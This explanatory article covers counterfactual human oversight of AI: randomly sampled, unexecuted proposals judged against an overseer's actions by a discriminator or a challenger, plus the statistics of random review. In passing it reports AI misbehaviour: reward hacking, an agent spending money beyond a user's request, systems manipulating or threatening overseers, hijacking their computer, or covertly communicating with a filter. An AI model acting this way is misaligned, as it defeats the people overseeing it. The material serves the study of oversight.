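# Human oversight of AI training through sampled unexecuted proposals and demonstrations

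## Background: learning from examples, from ratings and from a discriminator

Oversight through sampled, unexecuted proposals is a proposed method for training AI systems and monitoring them once they are in use. The system proposes an action and may attach a justification explaining why the action is desirable. In a small random share of cases, the system does not carry out the action. Instead, a human overseer independently decides what to do, and a second AI model guesses which answer came from the overseer and which from the system. Training then pushes the system towards answers that the second model cannot distinguish from the overseer's.

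Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out the parts of this scheme in a series of blog posts in the mid-2010s. He started from the problem that human control of each decision becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI grows more capable. The phrase comes from his summary of *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, a $50,000 research grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on the risks of powerful technologies. He proposed to study systems whose behaviour depends on what a human operator would have done if involved. Most of the scheme's vocabulary comes from ordinary machine learning.

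### Policies, training and deployment

Suppose a company hands its purchase approvals to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. For each employee's request, the agent sees the item, the price, the supplier and the department's remaining budget, then approves the order, refuses it, requests a second quote or refers it to a manager. Real companies are not far from this. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* describes a Wharton report which found that IT and purchasing use AI more often than any other corporate function.

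A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines a policy as giving every available action a probability in every situation, written π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. For a request for forty laptops, the purchasing system might give "approve" a probability of 90% and "ask for a second quote" a probability of 10%.

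In modern systems the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Training is the process of adjusting those numbers until the policy does well on the cases at hand. Deployment means putting the result to work on real requests. In the normal workflow, as Christiano describes it in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, engineers collect and label data, train the system and then deploy it, in that order. (Arbital was a website that hosted his posts.)

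### Learning from examples

The simplest way to train the purchasing system is to show it what a competent person did. The company has years of files in which its purchasing manager approved or refused requests. Each file is a demonstration, a recorded example of a person doing the task, which pairs a situation with a choice. Training adjusts the network to give the manager's choice a higher probability. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.1 when the network gave the choice 90% and about 2.3 when it gave 10%.

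This is imitation learning, and its simplest form is called behavioural cloning. Imitation learning is widespread. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy human translators, and transcription systems copy human transcribers. Chatbots also go through a stage of imitation learning, in which developers train them on example answers to teach them to respond to questions.

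Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that imitation learning does not in general aim to outperform the expert. However, the expert doesn't have to be available when a decision comes up, and training is usually faster than learning by trial and error. Demonstrations also omit how difficult a decision was. A file records that the manager approved an order but not whether she hesitated, so the model learns the same thing from a close call as from an obvious one.

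The more serious weakness is that errors compound. According to Santana, a small mistake by the system leads to a situation that the expert rarely or never met; the demonstrations offer little guidance there, so another mistake becomes more likely, and it leads even further from the situations the expert met. In the purchasing office, one oversized order in January could leave a February budget that the manager would never have allowed, so no file shows what she would do with it. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) is one known remedy. The system acts, the expert marks what she would have done in each situation the system reached, and training starts again on the enlarged collection. In a kart-racing game that Santana describes, this led to fewer failed laps than plain cloning, but it requires an expert who keeps answering questions throughout training.

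### Learning from rewards and ratings

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a numerical reward instead of examples. It acts, receives the reward, and adjusts its policy to get more reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F and can only turn the heater on or off. It gets one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds it has learned to turn the heater on when the room is cold, without ever being shown a demonstration.

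A reward for a system that does a company's purchasing is harder to write than one for a thermostat, which fits on one line. If the reward is the discount on the list price, the system will learn to buy cheap goods that break. The company could add terms for quality, delivery times and avoiding suppliers it would be embarrassed to deal with, but the reward would still leave something out.

Chatbot developers addressed the same difficulty with a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings to predict how much people will like an output. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions by imitating examples. They then collect human preferences, usually by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better, and train the reward model on the results. Finally,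 they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Lambert reports roughly 10,000 examples for the imitation step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. In such a scheme, the purchasing manager would compare two ways to handle a request and pick the better one, a few thousand times.

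The reward model only approximates what people want, and a system trained hard against it tends to find the places where the approximation is wrong. Scoring well on the training signal without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats it as closely related to specification gaming, the wider category in which a system satisfies the letter of any objective but not its intent. Lambert describes the typical course of a training run that goes wrong. The reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines, often because the model has learned to be long-winded and sound confident. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help, because the system really has improved at what the reward measures. A purchasing system trained on a manager's ratings could similarly learn to write soothing justifications rather than make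 better purchases.

How often models exploit loopholes depends on their training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, cites a comparison of two DeepSeek models on tasks that involved using software tools. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only one model family, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Some exploits can also be prevented by simpler means. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tightening the test environments cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 88%, with no loss of correct answers.

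Rules that people write for one another have loopholes as well. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) introduces 72 simulated settings with institutional rules, some of them real rules with later patches removed. Language models trained with reinforcement learning found ways to comply formally while defeating the rules' purpose, without being asked to. In a hypothetical office where orders above $10,000 need a second signature, a system rewarded for speed would have a reason to split a $12,000 order into two $6,000 orders.

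### Learning against a discriminator

A system can learn from human examples without copying them one by one and without anyone writing a reward. This method uses two models. The generator, which in the purchasing office is the system itself, produces outputs. The discriminator learns to tell these outputs from human ones. The generator's reward is high when the discriminator classifies its output as human.

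Santana illustrates one round of this with example scores. The discriminator gives an expert's behaviour 0.9, rating it as likely genuine, and the learner's 0.3. The learner's policy changes until its behaviour scores 0.7. The discriminator then trains again on the new behaviour and the expert's, and the learner's score drops to 0.5. The rounds continue until, ideally, the discriminator can no longer reliably tell the two apart.

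In the office, the discriminator might first learn that the manager always asks for a second quote from a new supplier and the system never does. Once the system has learned to ask, that clue no longer distinguishes the two, and the discriminator has to find another, perhaps that the manager is wary of large orders in the last week of the financial year. Nobody had to think of either rule beforehand. The standard also rises as the system improves, whereas an ordinary reward model's standard stays the same unless people keep supplying new ratings. But the discriminator uses any clue that works, whether or not it is relevant to good decisions. If the manager makes typing errors in her notes and the system does not, the system learns to make them too.

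### Why people cannot simply check everything

Having a person check every decision is the obvious safeguard, but it can take too much work to be practical. If the company handles 2,000 requests a day and a careful check takes ten minutes, checking takes 333 hours a day, or the full-time work of about forty people, which largely defeats the purpose of having the system. A person may also need minutes or hours to think through a decision that a machine reaches in seconds, especially if she first has to find out what the request was about.

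A system that passes thorough checks before deployment can still fail afterwards because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases it was trained on and the cases it meets in use. For example, prices move and suppliers change hands. Training data can also contain coincidences. Perhaps every order from one supplier was sound because a conscientious salesman handled the account, and he has since left. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models had to navigate city streets from written instructions. The researchers trained them with compass directions such as north and east, then tested them with left and right. Before this training, the model got 80.8% of steps correct on the left-and-right version. It got 1.3% after supervised imitation and 91.8% after reinforcement learning. The change was abrupt and artificial, and most shifts in a purchasing office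 would be gentler. Still, the imitator lost an ability it had before training, and its improving scores on compass directions did not reveal the loss.

Trial and error would keep the system up to date, but the system could learn from experience that a supplier is fraudulent only by paying it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues write in *Trial without Error* that systems are potentially dangerous during training because they have not yet learned to avoid actions that cause serious harm. Finished products make such mistakes too. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, Operator, an OpenAI agent that performs tasks on the web, reportedly spent $31.43 on a grocery delivery when the user had asked only for a price comparison. A log of the payment would not have prevented it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, likewise complains that payment tracking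 doesn't help when an agent buys something its owner didn't approve. Actions that are hard to undo are best judged before they happen.

### Four arrangements of supervision

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano lists three familiar kinds of supervision and adds a fourth. A fully autonomous system handles requests and makes payments without supervision. With a human in the loop, a person decides each case and the system does as she says. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used this approach for purchases when it had an AI agent named Claudius run a small shop. Claudius could research and compare suppliers online, but Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a human before buying. This is sensible for one shop, but the company with 2,000 requests a day cannot have a person decide every one.

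With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may override it. This takes less human labor, but the person has to check orders as fast as the system places them and spot the bad one before the payment goes through.

Christiano adds a human in the counterfactual loop. Whenever the system is about to act, there is a very small chance that it consults a person. Otherwise, it does what it predicts she would have told it to do. This is counterfactual oversight, and the sampling rate is the chance that any one decision comes up for review. Christiano uses a rate of 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000, as an illustration. At that rate, the system would consult the purchasing manager about once every fifty days. At 1%, she would have twenty cases a day and could give each one real attention. Because the answer isn't urgent, she could take hours or bring in colleagues,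 and Christiano also mentions a "democracy-in-the-loop".

He gives asset trading as a case where this should help. A rule such as "buy whatever will be worth more tomorrow" fails if the asset is about to be frozen, or if the purchase is legal but politically disastrous. Nobody can list all such exceptions in advance, but a person looking at the particular trade would object, and a system that predicts her objections can act on them without her. The sampling rate must still stay above zero, because an overseer who is consulted very rarely will forget how to do the job. The system also needs some of her actual judgements to predict the rest, and a weak system needs many.

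Random consultation doesn't prevent a system from wrongly predicting what the overseer would say and making mistakes that she would have caught. It also doesn't restrain a system that is trying to exclude people, and Christiano concedes that every form of oversight depends on the system's cooperation.

In the Arbital post on the counterfactual loop, the person's feedback may arrive long after the decision, so counterfactual oversight does not by itself require anyone to hold an action back. The pause comes from another of Christiano's posts, Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, where the overseer chooses her own action while the system's waits, and a discriminator compares the two. The full scheme therefore combines random sampling, unexecuted proposals and comparison with human examples, each of which can be used without the others. An auditor who pulls 1% of last year's invoices is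 sampling at random, but the money has already been spent. Anthropic's shop held back every purchase and sampled nothing. Researchers who train a discriminator on a fixed set of demonstrations compare the system with people, while the system acts freely, usually in a simulator. No published experiment seems to have combined all three. Most of the evidence concerns one at a time, and one can work where another fails. For example, a discriminator may separate human from machine decisions well in an office where the manager misjudges an order before it is placed.

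## How the scheme works, step by step

Christiano wrote his posts on the scheme for Medium, and Arbital carried copies. The central post, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is dated 19 September 2015 in the reference list of Taylor (2016), a research agenda of eight open problems in AI safety.

The Arbital copies of the other posts are undated, but their references to one another suggest an order. *Approval directed agents*, which proposes that a system should choose the actions a person would rate highest, came before the September post, which takes the idea for granted. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses the September proposal as recent work, and *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* links back to that discussion. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, the most detailed of the posts, probably also dates from autumn 2015. Christiano last edited the blog's index page, *Paul Christiano's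 AI control blog*, on 2 February 2016.

### The sampled comparison

In normal use, the system receives a description of the situation, including what its users want, and outputs an action x. Most of the time x goes ahead. Occasionally a person gets involved, either at random or because a second program, built to look for mistakes, has flagged x.

1. Everything pauses before x takes effect.
2. The overseer studies the situation without seeing x. The discriminator receives the same information, also without x.
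3. The overseer can query the discriminator to find out how it will judge different actions. She can also use other AI tools.
4. She decides on an action of her own, x′.
5. The discriminator receives x and x′ and guesses which is which.
6. If the guess is right, the discriminator receives +1 and the system −1. If it is wrong, the discriminator receives −1 and the system +1.

Training adjusts the system to maximize expected reward assuming the comparison takes place, although it usually doesn't. Because cases are sampled at random, nothing about a case shows in advance whether a person will review it, so the system has no basis for treating reviewed cases differently.

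Hiding x from the overseer prevents its wording from swaying her. A manager who has just read "approve, the 12% discount ends on Friday" may approve it with little scrutiny. Christiano does not give this as his reason for hiding x, but he does warn that AI systems may be able to manipulate people before they can imitate them.

He also does not specify which action is carried out afterwards. The natural choice is x′, since the overseer wants it done and has already worked it out. The payoffs are the same either way, because they depend only on the discriminator's guess. But the choice matters a great deal to the company, because if x goes ahead, the pause has only delayed a bad order.

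Suppose the discriminator guesses correctly with probability a. The system receives −1 with probability a and +1 with probability 1 − a, so its expected payoff is

−a + (1 − a) = 1 − 2a.

A discriminator that is always right gives the system −1 every time, and one that is right 75% of the time gives it −0.5 on average. At 50%, which is no better than guessing, the average is zero. The system is unlikely to average above zero for long, because a discriminator that was wrong more often than right could reverse its guesses.

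In the purchasing office, suppose the manager asks for a second quote on 90% of orders from new suppliers and approves the rest, while the system asks for one on only 40%. Suppose also that their choices are independent and that the discriminator has learned both frequencies. When the two answers differ, the discriminator attributes the request for a quote to the manager. This is correct in 54% of all cases (0.9 × 0.6) and wrong in 4% (0.1 × 0.4). In the other 42%, the answers match and the discriminator guesses at random, which adds 21 percentage points of correct guesses. Its accuracy is therefore 75%, and the system's expected payoff is −0.5. If the system instead asks for a second quote 90% of the time, its expected payoff rises to zero.

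But if the system asks for a second quote every time, its payoff falls to −0.1, because the manager's occasional approvals now distinguish her from the system. This holds even if a second quote is always the better choice. The system therefore scores higher by matching the manager's habits, including her lapses, than by being more careful than she is.

The calculation does not include the price or quality of the laptops, which Christiano considers an advantage. Only the overseer is trying to do the task well, while the two AI models are playing a guessing game, so he thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely. An overseer would almost never choose a disastrous action, so a discriminator able to recognise a disaster would attribute it to the system, and the system would lose the round. Christiano adds that developers could also reject any action that the discriminator rates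 as probably coming from the system.

### Why the overseer imitates the system

Imitation can go wrong when the person does something the system can't do. Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that the result then depends on how the system approximates behavior it can't reproduce. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* illustrates this with a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player cannot learn to do. The discriminator learns that any player who collects a star is human. Training then pushes the AI player to chase stars, and it may score very few points even though it could have matched the human's score by other means.

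In the office, the manager might telephone a new supplier before ordering. If the system has no telephone, the discriminator can tell it apart from the manager by the missing call alone, so the system loses no matter how sensible its orders are.

Christiano's remedy, meeting halfway, is for the overseer to do the task in a way that the system can imitate. In the game, the human player stops collecting stars. In the office, the manager looks the supplier up in a register of companies, which the system can also do. She must still get the purchase right, but she picks a good way of doing so that the discriminator will classify as the system's. She and the system are in effect working together to prevent the discriminator from telling them apart.

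To do this, she has to know which clues the discriminator uses. If it uses a weighted sum of a few features, she may be able to read the weights. A neural network is harder to inspect. She could draft several actions and see how its output changes, or developers could build a more transparent discriminator or train it to explain its judgements. AI tools could also help her. In the video game, the human might give an AI-controlled character instructions such as "move to this point", so that the fine movements look like a machine's but the human still decides the plan. After she changes her behaviour, the discriminator trains again and finds another clue, and she adjusts again.

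Christiano built this on generative adversarial networks (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014), which are the general form of the generator-and-discriminator arrangement, and on apprenticeship learning (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). In apprenticeship learning, one algorithm looks for a rule that separates the expert from every policy the learner has tried so far, and another searches for a policy that the rule classifies as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the learner could do as well as the expert on any such rule. Christiano was more interested in learners that could not, so he asked the expert to adapt.

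It is important that the discriminator trains on every policy the learner has tried so far. If it trained only on the latest one, the learner could keep alternating between the same behaviours. For example, it might write long notes until the discriminator learned to spot them, switch to short ones, and switch back once the discriminator could no longer spot long ones. Christiano mentions that training against all past policies with equal weight and rewarding unpredictable play is a simple way to prevent this.

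Christiano also relies on the fact that, in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the order of play can change without changing the game's essential character. The discriminator can therefore fix its model first, so the overseer has to inspect only that model and not everything the discriminator might learn later. But the discriminator must then anticipate how she will approach the task. A weak discriminator can't do this and needs many rounds of correction. Christiano hoped that stronger models would need few or none, which matters if people are to review only a tiny share of decisions.

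Ideally, the process stops when the discriminator cannot tell the system's proposals from the overseer's demonstrations. It can also stop because the overseer cannot do the task in any way that resembles the system's, or because the system cannot imitate her. The scheme can teach only what falls within the "intersection" of their abilities, as Christiano calls it.

### Justified actions

So far the discriminator has compared actions alone, which works best when each action is a complete piece of work. According to *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, a system that imitates a whole course of action should do roughly as well as the expert by any standard of quality that the discriminator can learn to detect. A single step is harder to judge because its value depends on what comes after it. For example, a discriminator may easily tell a winning sequence of moves in a board game from a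 losing one without being able to tell a good move from a bad one.

Purchasing decisions are often steps of this kind. At the end of a quarter, it is fairly easy to see whether the office stayed within budget and got what it needed, but refusing one $900 monitor in January shows very little. The manager might refuse it because she is saving for a server in March, while the system might refuse it because it misread the price as $9,000. Both outputs are "refuse", so the discriminator can't tell which one came from the manager.

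Christiano extends the scheme by comparing justified actions, which are single steps with an explanation of why they are desirable. The manager would write "refuse, we need the money for the server", and the system would write "refuse, $9,000 is too much for a monitor". The discriminator can now tell them apart, and the system receives −1 even though it chose the same action as the manager. Christiano thought this could speed up learning and make the learned behaviour more robust.

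The explanation need not be in prose. For the board game Go, he suggests training a system to predict a human player's move and which groups of stones the player considers alive or dead. In the office, the equivalent might be a forecast of the budget for each remaining month. A forecast helps because it gives the discriminator numbers to compare.

The method demands more of the discriminator as well as the overseer. Taylor describes a discriminator that understands grammar but not content. It would train a system to write grammatical answers whether or not they were correct. A discriminator with the same weakness would reward purchasing notes that merely sounded like the manager's.

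Christiano therefore also suggested using a second system as a critic. One system chooses an action and justifies it, and the other criticises the proposal. A person can take either role while an AI takes the other, and the discriminator makes predictions about both. If the purchasing system refuses an order because the budget has run out, the critic might object that a new budget starts on Monday. At other times the manager writes the objection herself, and the critic is trained towards objections like hers. The post reports no experiment on whether these exchanges help anyone judge a step.

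He expected the data to be expensive because existing records rarely contain the reasons for each step. He said he would not be surprised to spend thousands of dollars or hundreds of hours collecting it. He proposed starting with board games, turn-based video games, puzzles, simple pictures and music. He left out real-time tasks because the expert would have no chance to consult AI tools or divide the work into steps.

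### The version with a challenger

An overseer can also judge the system's action instead of producing one of her own, which is called approval training. *Approval directed agents* gives the basic rule that the system should estimate how highly the overseer would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then take the action with the highest expected rating. The system can act differently than she would, as long as she would rate its action highly.

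*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the rule into a procedure with two learning systems. One proposes actions, and the other, the challenger, can object to them.

1. The proposing system outputs an action. In 99% of cases it goes ahead, and the procedure moves on to the next decision.
2. In the other 1%, the challenger receives a turn. If it does not object, the action goes ahead and the challenger receives 0.
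3. If it objects, the overseer has to score both the proposal and the challenge.
4. She may call on any number of AI assistants that work by the same procedure, except that every one of their actions goes to a challenger.
5. She gives the proposing system +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and the challenger +1 or −1 depending on whether the objection was appropriate.
6. Nobody carries out the challenged action. The procedure returns to the beginning and the system makes a new proposal.

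The scheme therefore holds back fewer than 1% of actions. At 2,000 requests a day, twenty would reach the challenger. If it objected to a quarter of them, the manager would score five proposals and the other fifteen would go ahead. In Christiano's simpler summary at the top of the post, there is no challenger, and the person scores every sampled action on a scale from −1 to 1.

If the overseer will side with the challenger with probability q, an objection has an expected reward of q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. Staying silent has a reward of zero, so the challenger gains by objecting only when the overseer is more likely than not to agree. An order with a 30% chance of being unacceptable would therefore go through, even if it were large enough to ruin the company, unless the overseer made a point of rewarding challenges to serious risks. The proposing system also gets no correction for mistakes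 the challenger misses, because only challenged proposals receive a score.

The sixth step has another gap, because no step forbids the system from making the same proposal again. One score of −1 may change a large network very little, and a repeated proposal would have at least a 99% chance of going ahead. A company that used this procedure would presumably add a rule against repeating proposals.

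The overseer's scoring rule also matters. In an example from *Approval directed agents*, an AI driver has to decide whether to cross a bridge. It believes that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it is safe. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so the driver crosses. Christiano proposes that the overseer either rate the choice by what the driver knew at the time or make the penalty for a collapse much larger than the penalty for caution. For example, if turning back earned 0.995, a safe crossing 1 and a collapse 0, the driver would turn back, because crossing would still have an expected rating of only 0.99. An overseer limited to +1 and −1 can't make such fine distinctions, so she has to judge a purchase by what the system could have known when it proposed it.

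Christiano rests the approval version on three hopes.

**Explicability** is the hope that AI systems can explain their choices nearly as well as they can make them, even if the explanation takes longer. The explanation has to be rigorous enough to separate correct actions from incorrect ones. This is hard to achieve. For example, it is easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to have it explain to a person why a particular motor command was appropriate.

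**Efficacy** is the hope that an overseer with AI assistants can evaluate proposals as if she were as intelligent as her assistants. She has to do this without an outside source of correct answers, since she chooses every instruction to her assistants herself. Being more intelligent than the system isn't enough. In Taylor's example, a program that writes novels copies an existing one and changes the wording to defeat a text search. A more intelligent reader could easily miss the plagiarism, although it would be obvious with the two books side by side.

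**Soundness** is the hope that the system can't learn to get good scores by undermining the evaluation. Christiano distinguishes recoverable attacks, such as a lie that the challenger or an assistant may expose, from unrecoverable ones. If a proposal contains a threat to the overseer or code that takes over her computer, she may register her approval before anyone can object. Practice runs can reveal some weaknesses, but they don't help against an attack that must not succeed even once.

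In an earlier draft, a slightly less intelligent program would filter anything from either system before the overseer read it, as a further safeguard. Christiano dropped the filter after realising that the more capable systems might implicitly communicate with it, so its limited intelligence guaranteed nothing. He called this a possible "bad omen of surprises to come".

He nevertheless thought people could already write code for the procedure in 2015, though it would not perform well in most areas. His demanding standard for eventual success was that if developers can automate a task at a certain cost, an approval-trained system should be able to do it for not much more, in a way the overseer is happy with. For example, if an AI could design a rocket in pursuit of some unrelated goal, people should be able to get the rocket without unwelcome side effects.

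### One purchase in both versions

The two versions differ in what the person sees and what she contributes.

| | Imitation version (*Mimicry and meeting halfway*) | Approval version (*Concrete approval-directed agents*) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the proposal | The discriminator, once the overseer has chosen her own action | The challenger in every sampled case, and the overseer if the challenger objects |
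| What the person supplies | A reference action | A score for the proposal and a score for the challenge |
| What the system's training maximises | The chance that the discriminator takes its action for the person's | The score that the overseer gives when she reviews a proposal |
| What happens to a sampled proposal | It waits for the comparison; Christiano does not specify what follows | It goes ahead without a challenge and lapses with one |

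Suppose an employee asks to buy forty laptops for $36,000 from a supplier the company has never used. The system proposes to approve the order, and the case happens to be in the sample.

In the imitation version, the manager sees the request but not the proposal. She would like to phone the supplier's other customers, but the discriminator would recognise that as hers. She decides to request a second quote instead, which the system could also have done. The discriminator receives "approve" and "request a second quote" and correctly identifies the second as the manager's. The discriminator gets +1 and the system gets −1, and training makes the system less likely to approve such orders outright. If the system had also requested a second quote, in similar words, the discriminator would have had to guess, and the system's expected payoff would have been zero.

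In the approval version, the challenger sees the proposal first. If it doesn't object, the order goes out and the system receives no score. If it objects that the supplier is unknown, the manager reads the proposal, asks an assistant to check the company register, and learns that the supplier was founded three weeks ago. She gives the system −1 and the challenger +1. If the check had shown a sound firm with good prices, she might have given the system +1 and the challenger −1. Even then the order would not go out, because the procedure restarts after every challenge.

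Now suppose the system notices forty unused laptops in the company's warehouse and proposes to send those, which would save $36,000. The manager would never have thought of this. In the imitation version, the discriminator may therefore identify the proposal as the system's, and the system would lose a point. In the approval version, the manager can recognise that the idea is good and give it +1, but she can also be persuaded to approve a bad one. For example, a proposal to pay the new supplier in advance could win her approval by confidently describing the discount this would secure. It couldn't influence her decision in the imitation version, because she wouldn't read it before deciding.

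Christiano saw the same trade-off: he thought approval suited weak systems that were unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suited very powerful ones that could copy a person successfully. He designed meeting halfway for the many systems that are strong in some respects and weak in others. In *Concrete approval-directed agents* he returns to imitation as a possible defence if systems learn to manipulate the people who score them.

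### Bootstrapping past human ability

Both versions limit what the system can do. An approval-trained system takes an action only if it looks good to both the system and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of its decisions. A system that closely imitates a person can do only what that person can already do. Christiano preferred this close copying to a looser kind, in which the system infers the expert's goal and pursues it by other means. He did not trust an inferred goal as a basis for judging behaviour very different from the expert's.

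Reviewing only a sample slightly raises the limit on the system's performance, because the overseer has time to examine small steps that nobody would normally check. To raise it further, Christiano proposed bootstrapping, in which the overseer works with AI assistants trained by the same method and the next system learns from their joint work. In the imitation version, the next system copies a person working with assistants instead of a person alone. The assistants help the overseer score proposals in the approval version.

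*Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* suggests that a chess player might want one assistant to evaluate moves and another to identify the most important features of a position. The player would then have to demonstrate those jobs as well as choosing moves, so that the assistants could learn them. Similarly, a purchasing manager might teach an assistant to read company accounts. With its help she would make better decisions about suppliers, the purchasing system would learn from those decisions, and an improved version could then assist her. Developers could also give her the latest version continuously and train it as she works, instead of training it in separate generations.

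The assistants also need supervision, which can require many more reviews. In the approval version, a challenger examines all their actions, and each challenge leads to another review. If each review involves ten assistant actions and the challengers object to 5% of them, every review causes half a further review on average, for an expected total of two reviews, including the original. If the challengers object to 10%, every review causes another on average, and the expected total has no limit. The procedure is practical only if the assistants are reliable enough that objections are rare.

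Another risk is that the person contributes nothing. Christiano noted that in some tasks bootstrapping amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with an unnecessary human in the middle, which makes the data much more expensive. A convincing demonstration would have to show that her judgement added enough to justify the expense. He wrote in *Concrete approval-directed agents* that, as far as he knew, nobody had studied the process. He was less sure that it would work with meeting halfway than with approval, because meeting halfway also requires the assistants to help the overseer understand and satisfy the discriminator.

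Christiano later developed the idea with Shlegeris and Amodei in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), which starts from tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge directly. Their method, iterated amplification, builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones. For example, a manager who could not assess a ten-year supply contract as a whole might have assistants examine the prices, the supplier's finances and the penalty clauses, and then combine their answers. The next system would train on the combined answer, and she could use it as an assistant on a larger contract.

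## Theory: what random sampling of decisions guarantees

Even with AI assistants, the overseer reviews only a small share of the system's decisions, so she needs to learn something from those reviews about the decisions she never sees. Reviews often fail to provide this. For example, an auditor who announces his visits a week ahead learns only how the office behaves when it expects an audit. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that random review avoids this problem if decisions are selected for review after the system has made them.

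### Why reviewed cases match the rest

When training data no longer fits the cases in use, engineers ordinarily keep collecting data after deployment and try to make it resemble the real cases. Christiano takes both remedies to their limit, so that ideally training would never stop and its data would be a random subset of the real cases. Counterfactual oversight adds the condition that any case can still become a training case after the system has decided it.

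Write s for the situation, x for the system's action and q for the result of the draw, with q = 1 if the overseer reviews the case. If the draw is a coin flip that comes up "review" with probability p, whatever s and x are, then

P(s, x | q = 1) = P(s, x).

On average, the reviewed cases contain the same mix of situations and actions as all the cases. If 3% of the purchasing system's decisions are hasty approvals of new suppliers, then on average 3% of the reviewed decisions are too.

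The late draw keeps q from affecting the choice of x. If the office drew its sample at nine in the morning and marked the files, the system could be careful with the marked files and careless with the rest. Reviewing every hundredth order would be no better, because the system could learn the pattern. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models notice that they are being tested, but with a late draw, the sample doesn't exist yet when the system makes its choice. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator for this, and he considers the arrangement overkill for most systems. He wanted to check that a practical solution exists for the extreme cases.

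The office also has to keep its random reviews separate from any others. In the full scheme, a second program can flag suspicious proposals for review. If it flags fifty orders a day and the coin selects twenty, only those twenty are representative. The flagged orders may make good training examples, but an error rate calculated from all seventy would probably be far too high.

With that precaution, the average quality of the reviewed decisions is an unbiased estimate of the average quality of all decisions. The system also trains on the cases it faces, so if a coincidence it relies on stops holding in March, relying on it starts to lower the system's score that month. Christiano concluded that a capable system which keeps learning this way is unlikely to "predictably behave badly" because of such coincidences.

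A theorem by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, makes part of this precise. It concerns regret, which here means how many more mistakes a learner makes than the best fixed rule it could have followed. Take a learner that sees the correct answer after every decision and has a regret of at most R(k) after k decisions. Now let it make T decisions but show it each correct answer only with probability k/T, after it has acted. Its expected regret is then at most

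(T/k) × R(k).

Suppose the fully informed learner makes at most 50 excess mistakes in 10,000 decisions. With a 1% sampling rate, the same learner makes at most 5,000 in a million decisions and needs about 10,000 reviews. The excess error rate is at most 0.5% in both cases, but sampling covers a hundred times as many decisions with about the same number of answers. The proof counts every reviewed mistake a hundred times, which gives the right total on average because the action doesn't affect whether a decision is reviewed. The result holds even if an adversary picks each new case based on everything that has happened so far, so conditions may change during deployment. But it applies only to learners with a known bound R, and nobody has proved a useful one for large neural networks.

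### How many failures get through

An overseer cannot judge any single unreviewed decision from an average. Suppose she reviews each decision with probability p, a fraction f of the system's decisions are failures, and she recognises every failure she reviews. Each decision then has probability pf of being a sampled failure, so the first sampled failure comes after 1/(pf) decisions on average. By then the system has produced about 1/p failures. The overseer stopped only the last of them, so about 1/p − 1 went ahead.

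That last figure does not depend on the failure rate f. When failures are rarer, the overseer takes longer to see one, but at a sampling rate of 1%, about 99 still go ahead before that happens.

For a system that makes a million decisions a day and fails once in 10,000, the two sampling rates from earlier compare as follows.

| | p = 1% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 10,000 | 10 |
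| Failures per day | 100 | 100 |
| Average wait for the first sampled failure | 1 day | 1,000 days |
| Average number of failures carried out before it | 99 | 99,999 |

At ten minutes a review, the higher rate needs about 200 full-time reviewers. The lower rate takes one person less than two hours a day, but she waits almost three years to see her first failure. The wait also depends on chance. At a 1% sampling rate, there is a 37% chance that the first hundred failures all go unreviewed and a 5% chance that the first three hundred do.

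A clean record is weak evidence at low sampling rates. After a hundred days of sampling 0.001% of decisions, the overseer has reviewed 1,000 decisions and has a 90% chance of having seen no failures. By the usual 95% standard, seeing none rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, thirty times the true rate. If she had sampled 1% instead, she would have reviewed a million decisions and found roughly a hundred failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

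Small companies wait longer for their first sampled failure because they make fewer decisions. The purchasing office, which handles 2,000 requests a day and samples 1% of them, would wait 500 working days on average if its system also failed once in 10,000 requests.

### Low stakes and high stakes

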